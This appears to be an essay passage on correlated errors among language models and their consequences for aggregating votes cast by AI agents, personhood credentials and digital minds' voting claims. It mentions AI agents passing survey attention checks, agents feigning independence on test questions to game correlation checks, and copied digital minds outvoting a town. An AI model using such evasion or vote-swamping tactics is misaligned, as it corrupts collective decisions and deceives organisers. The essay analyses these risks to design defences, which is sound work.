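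The effective-number formula is only a guide for majority votes. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that the correct limit depends on how often shared causes push voters' chance of being right below 50%. Suppose the members of two very large panels are each right 75% of the time. In the first panel, each member has a 60% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 90% chance on the rest. In the second, each has an 80% chance on nine questions in ten and a 30% chance on the tenth. In both panels the correlation between two members' errors is 0.12, so the effective number is about eight. The first panel's majority is almost always right, because its members have a better than even chance on every question. The second panel's majority is wrong on the one question in ten where each member has a 30% chance, and adding members makes it more certain to be wrong on those questions.

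### How often different models make the same mistake

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349, each with more than 12,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

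*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when 15 models answered questions about Colombian law, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

These studies measure how often wrong answers match, not the c in the formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured c. Nine models from seven families judged, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where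 independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%, even after allowing for some pairs being harder than others. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or inferring which ones to trust with a standard statistical method, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall on any of four datasets. On two other sets of sentence pairs, the best single judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though identifying the best judge requires knowing some of the answers.

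People make correlated errors too. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per pair were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. That comparison somewhat favours people, because it scores them against their own group's majority and uses ten labels instead of nine. The contrast is similar in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites as typical of human forecasters. By the formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

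### What copies, prompts and personas add

Copies of one model can give different answers because a model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models each yes-or-no question 25 times, covering general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Neither majority voting nor any of four other rules for combining answers consistently beat a single answer. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

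The researchers also showed models random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, so shared knowledge could not explain any agreement. Some pairs of models still had a correlation as high as 0.35.

Letting copies discuss a question doesn't make them more independent. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran up to 30 copies of a small Qwen model in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). On hard multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost completely before any discussion, and after debate the 30 gave about as many distinct answers as one or two independent agents would. This measure counts agreement whether the answer is right or wrong, so a team that was always right would also count as one agent. On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 copies that each revised their own work were about as diverse as six independent agents, and debate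 reduced this to 1.8.

Accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose from 10% to between 26% and 28%, but it rose about as much when each copy reread only its own answer as when it read the others', so the benefit came from a second attempt. Teams that mixed three model families had lower correlations, which raised the limit on the multiple-choice questions from about 1.2 effective agents to 1.9.

Changes of wording matter little as well. When Kohli rephrased the instructions, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature, the nine judges were still worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94, so the reasoning made their errors more alike. Kohli did not test personas, which are prompts that give each agent a character, such as a careful logician. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent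 Systems via Diversity*, did, using three small models and seven sets of questions:

| Voting agents | Number needed to match 16 identical agents | Best accuracy with up to 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 16 | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models, one prompt | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Eight agents with personas matched 16 without, but adding identical agents had almost stopped improving accuracy well before 16, which makes the match less impressive. Personas raised the best single-model accuracy by only half a point. They helped much more when the agents also used different models. The single-model results are averages over all three models, so part of the mixed teams' lead may come from the stronger models in them.

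Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, reached a similar result with numerical estimates. Three models guessed people's weights, the mass of small objects and the prices of products from photographs. Repeating a question at different temperatures brought no significant benefit, but the median of the three models' answers beat 68% of individual guesses on average. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the other too high, so their biases partly cancelled, whereas copies of any one model would have shared its bias.

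Some results are more favourable to voting. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, combined estimates within and across models and cut the average percentage error by up to 37 points. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 answers by one model to each problem in a mathematics competition and had other models help choose among them. The chosen answer was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% when the model's most common answer was used. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is six problems. On six other sets of questions, the gain ranged from 0.5 to 7.2 points.

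The kind of mistake the models make can reconcile these findings. In open-ended mathematics, slips often produce many different wrong numbers, so an answer that a third of the copies reach can win because no wrong answer gets as many votes. On a yes-or-no question, every copy that errs gives the same wrong answer. Voting among copies can therefore remove random slips but not a misconception built into the model. Most of these experiments used small models or ones from 2024 and 2025, but Kim and colleagues found that accurate models err more alike, which gives little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

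For questions of fact, an organiser should estimate the correlation from questions with known answers instead of counting agents, models or principals. If Ruth has a stake in the pond, she could try to defeat this by giving her agents different random mistakes on the test questions, so that they look independent, and the same answer on the question she cares about. She could also enter several slightly fine-tuned versions of one model. Berker and colleagues treat such versions as possible clones when models are the options being ranked. The organiser therefore still needs to know who supplied the agents.

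### One vote per verified person

For preferences, the natural unit to count is the principal, but an organiser must identify principals to count them. Language models have made identification more urgent. Sean Westwood showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) that an AI agent with an invented biography passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in online surveys. He calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the American election of 2024. He demonstrated the vulnerability but did not discover an actual attack. People have flooded public consultations, however. The New York attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a federal internet rule in 2017 were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of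 them. His software predated today's language models, which can word every comment differently.

Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from it, and gives her one. When she joins a website, cryptography lets her prove that she holds a valid credential without revealing which. The site receives a pseudonym for her that is always the same there, so she can't join twice. Her pseudonym is different on every other site, and neither the issuer nor other sites can link her accounts.

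In the garden vote, this gives the same result as counting principals. Ruth has one vote however many agents she runs, and Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev have one vote each even though they share a model. A person can also have an agent vote for her, as long as the vote uses her credential.

The privacy these credentials offer depends on the system around them. An issuer that checks passports or scans irises must hold sensitive data, at least briefly, and a site can still learn who someone is from what she writes. If credentials become common, sites may demand them where people used to take part anonymously without proving anything. A single issuer could also shut someone out of every site that relied on it. Having several issuers reduces that danger, but a person may then collect a credential from each, so with five issuers one person could get five votes.

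Excluding people may be the more serious problem in a vote. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and others can't travel to an office or use a smartphone. If those people differ from the rest, as poor or elderly people may, leaving them out biases the result even though every remaining vote is real. Conitzer and colleagues point out that some people affected by a decision, such as small children, may need someone else to represent them. A parent voting on a child's behalf would have a good reason to cast two votes, but a strict limit of one per credential would prevent it.

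A credential also doesn't show whose interests a vote serves. Ruth could pay 50 people to let her use their credentials. An issuer can make this harder by tying each credential to a device or periodically asking for fresh proof, but this adds to the burden on honest users.

### A charge for each vote

Charging for votes doesn't require knowing who the voters are. A charge can remove the reason to buy extra votes if the voting rule limits how much each one changes the result, but that limit must be very strict when agents are cheap. Westwood put the cost of a synthetic survey response at about five cents, so 52 of them would cost $2.60. An organiser who relied on the effort of answering as the charge would have to assume it was close to zero.

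The organiser could instead charge money for each vote. The fee is the same whichever model an agent uses, so Ana and her neighbours lose nothing by sharing a model, and Ruth has to pay for each of her eight agents. But a dollar means less to a company than to a pensioner, so a fee high enough to deter the company would keep many people from voting. Making each person's first vote free would avoid this, but the organiser would have to check who people are to ensure that each gets only one free vote.

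### A discount for voters who agree

Another approach leaves identities alone and gives less weight to accounts that behave alike. The best-developed proposals come from quadratic funding, a method of dividing a pool of money among public projects that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl described in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019). If people contribute amounts c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub> and so on to a project, the project receives

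(√c<sub>1</sub> + √c<sub>2</sub> + …)²,

and the pool pays the difference between this and what people gave. Many small contributions attract a larger subsidy than one big one, so splitting pays, as it does in quadratic voting.

Miller, Weyl and Erichsen argued in *Beyond Collusion Resistance* (2022) that the rule should take account of contributors' social ties, an approach they call plural funding. In a simple version, the rule adds up the contributions within each group before taking the square root. Suppose 16 accounts each give $1 to a playground:

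| How the rule treats the 16 accounts | Playground receives | Paid by the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 16 separate contributors | $256 | $240 |
| Four groups of four | $64 | $48 |
| One group | $16 | $0 |

If Ruth runs all 16 accounts, the last row is right, because she should get no subsidy for splitting $16. But if the accounts belong to 16 parents on the same street, the same rule takes away $240 that quadratic funding was meant to give them. The evidence of a connection may look the same in both cases.

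Buterin earlier proposed a version that uses only past contributions. It divides the subsidy into a part for each pair of contributors and multiplies that part by M/(M + s), where M is a fixed number and s measures how much the pair have given to the same projects. This reduces the subsidy even for strangers who simply agree about which projects are good. If M is 1 and two strangers have each given $1 to each of the same nine projects, s is 9 and their joint subsidy falls to a tenth.

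There is a case for giving less weight to supporters who usually agree when the aim is to find projects with broad support. A playground with backers in four streets that rarely agree probably benefits more people than one with the same number of backers in a single street. The case is much weaker for a vote, where each person has a claim to an equal say whether or not others share her views. If an organiser applied the effective-number formula to ballots, 90 people whose ballots had a correlation of 0.9 would count for 1.1 votes in total, and any two people with unrelated voting records could outvote them. The formula is valid when agreement means that one piece of evidence has been counted several times, but voters who agree each have a preference of their own.

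A discount for sharing a model would be even harder to defend. Ana may have chosen her agent because it was free, and she would lose influence whenever a stranger chose the same one. A discount based on similar output would still penalize people who picked different companies' models, since good models tend to make the same errors. Ruth could also easily evade it by making her agents disagree on matters she doesn't care about.

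Sharing a model creates a separate problem, because the agents may all make the same mistake about what their principals want, which is partly a question of fact. Suppose 60 of 100 people want a pond and 40 want a bench. If agents misreport a random tenth of the votes on each side, the pond still wins by 58 to 42. If a bias in the model instead turns a fifth of the pond votes into bench votes and leaves the bench votes unchanged, the bench wins by 52 to 48.

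Kim and colleagues found a comparable effect in a simulation of hiring. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people independently. Giving each firm's decision less weight would not have helped those applicants, just as giving Ana's vote less weight would not correct her agent's mistake. Showing people their agents' ballots before the count would let those who checked them correct such mistakes.

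### If the agents themselves had a claim to vote

So far, agents have had no votes of their own and have only cast their principals' votes. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) and *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider what would follow if some digital minds had interests that deserved political weight. A human voter takes about 18 years to raise and may reject her parents' politics. Someone with enough hardware could copy a digital mind in minutes, and the copies would start with the original's values. If one mind and all its copies were duplicated every day, they would outnumber a town of 10,000 voters within two weeks. A society that gave every mind an equal vote and let anyone make copies would in effect let whoever owned the most computers decide its elections. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that one person, one vote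 would need some modification.

One reply is that the problem doesn't arise yet, because a claim to vote requires interests of one's own and nobody has shown that present systems have any. That settles what to do with Ruth's agents today, but not what to do if the evidence changes. Another reply is that human electorates also grow, through births and immigration, and democracies don't reduce the votes of large families. But a family can't grow into a majority within a month, as a group of copied agents could. Countries often make newcomers wait for citizenship, and a similar waiting period for new copies would slow down a takeover, although an owner who planned ahead could make the copies early.

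A society could also license copying, but this would deny digital minds a freedom that people have. It could reserve a fixed share of seats for each kind of mind, but this would give up equal votes. Or it could divide the original's vote among the copies. Copying would then bring no extra influence, just as splitting shares brings none when votes are proportional to shares. This seems fair when a mind has just made a thousand copies that all want the same things, but less fair after ten years, when each copy has its own work, friends and opinions and still has only a thousandth of a vote.

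A correlation discount could increase the copies' total weight as their views diverged. It is better justified here than among the neighbours, because the copies' initial agreement comes only from duplication. But it would give the copies a reason to disagree on small questions so that they counted for more on the ones they cared about.
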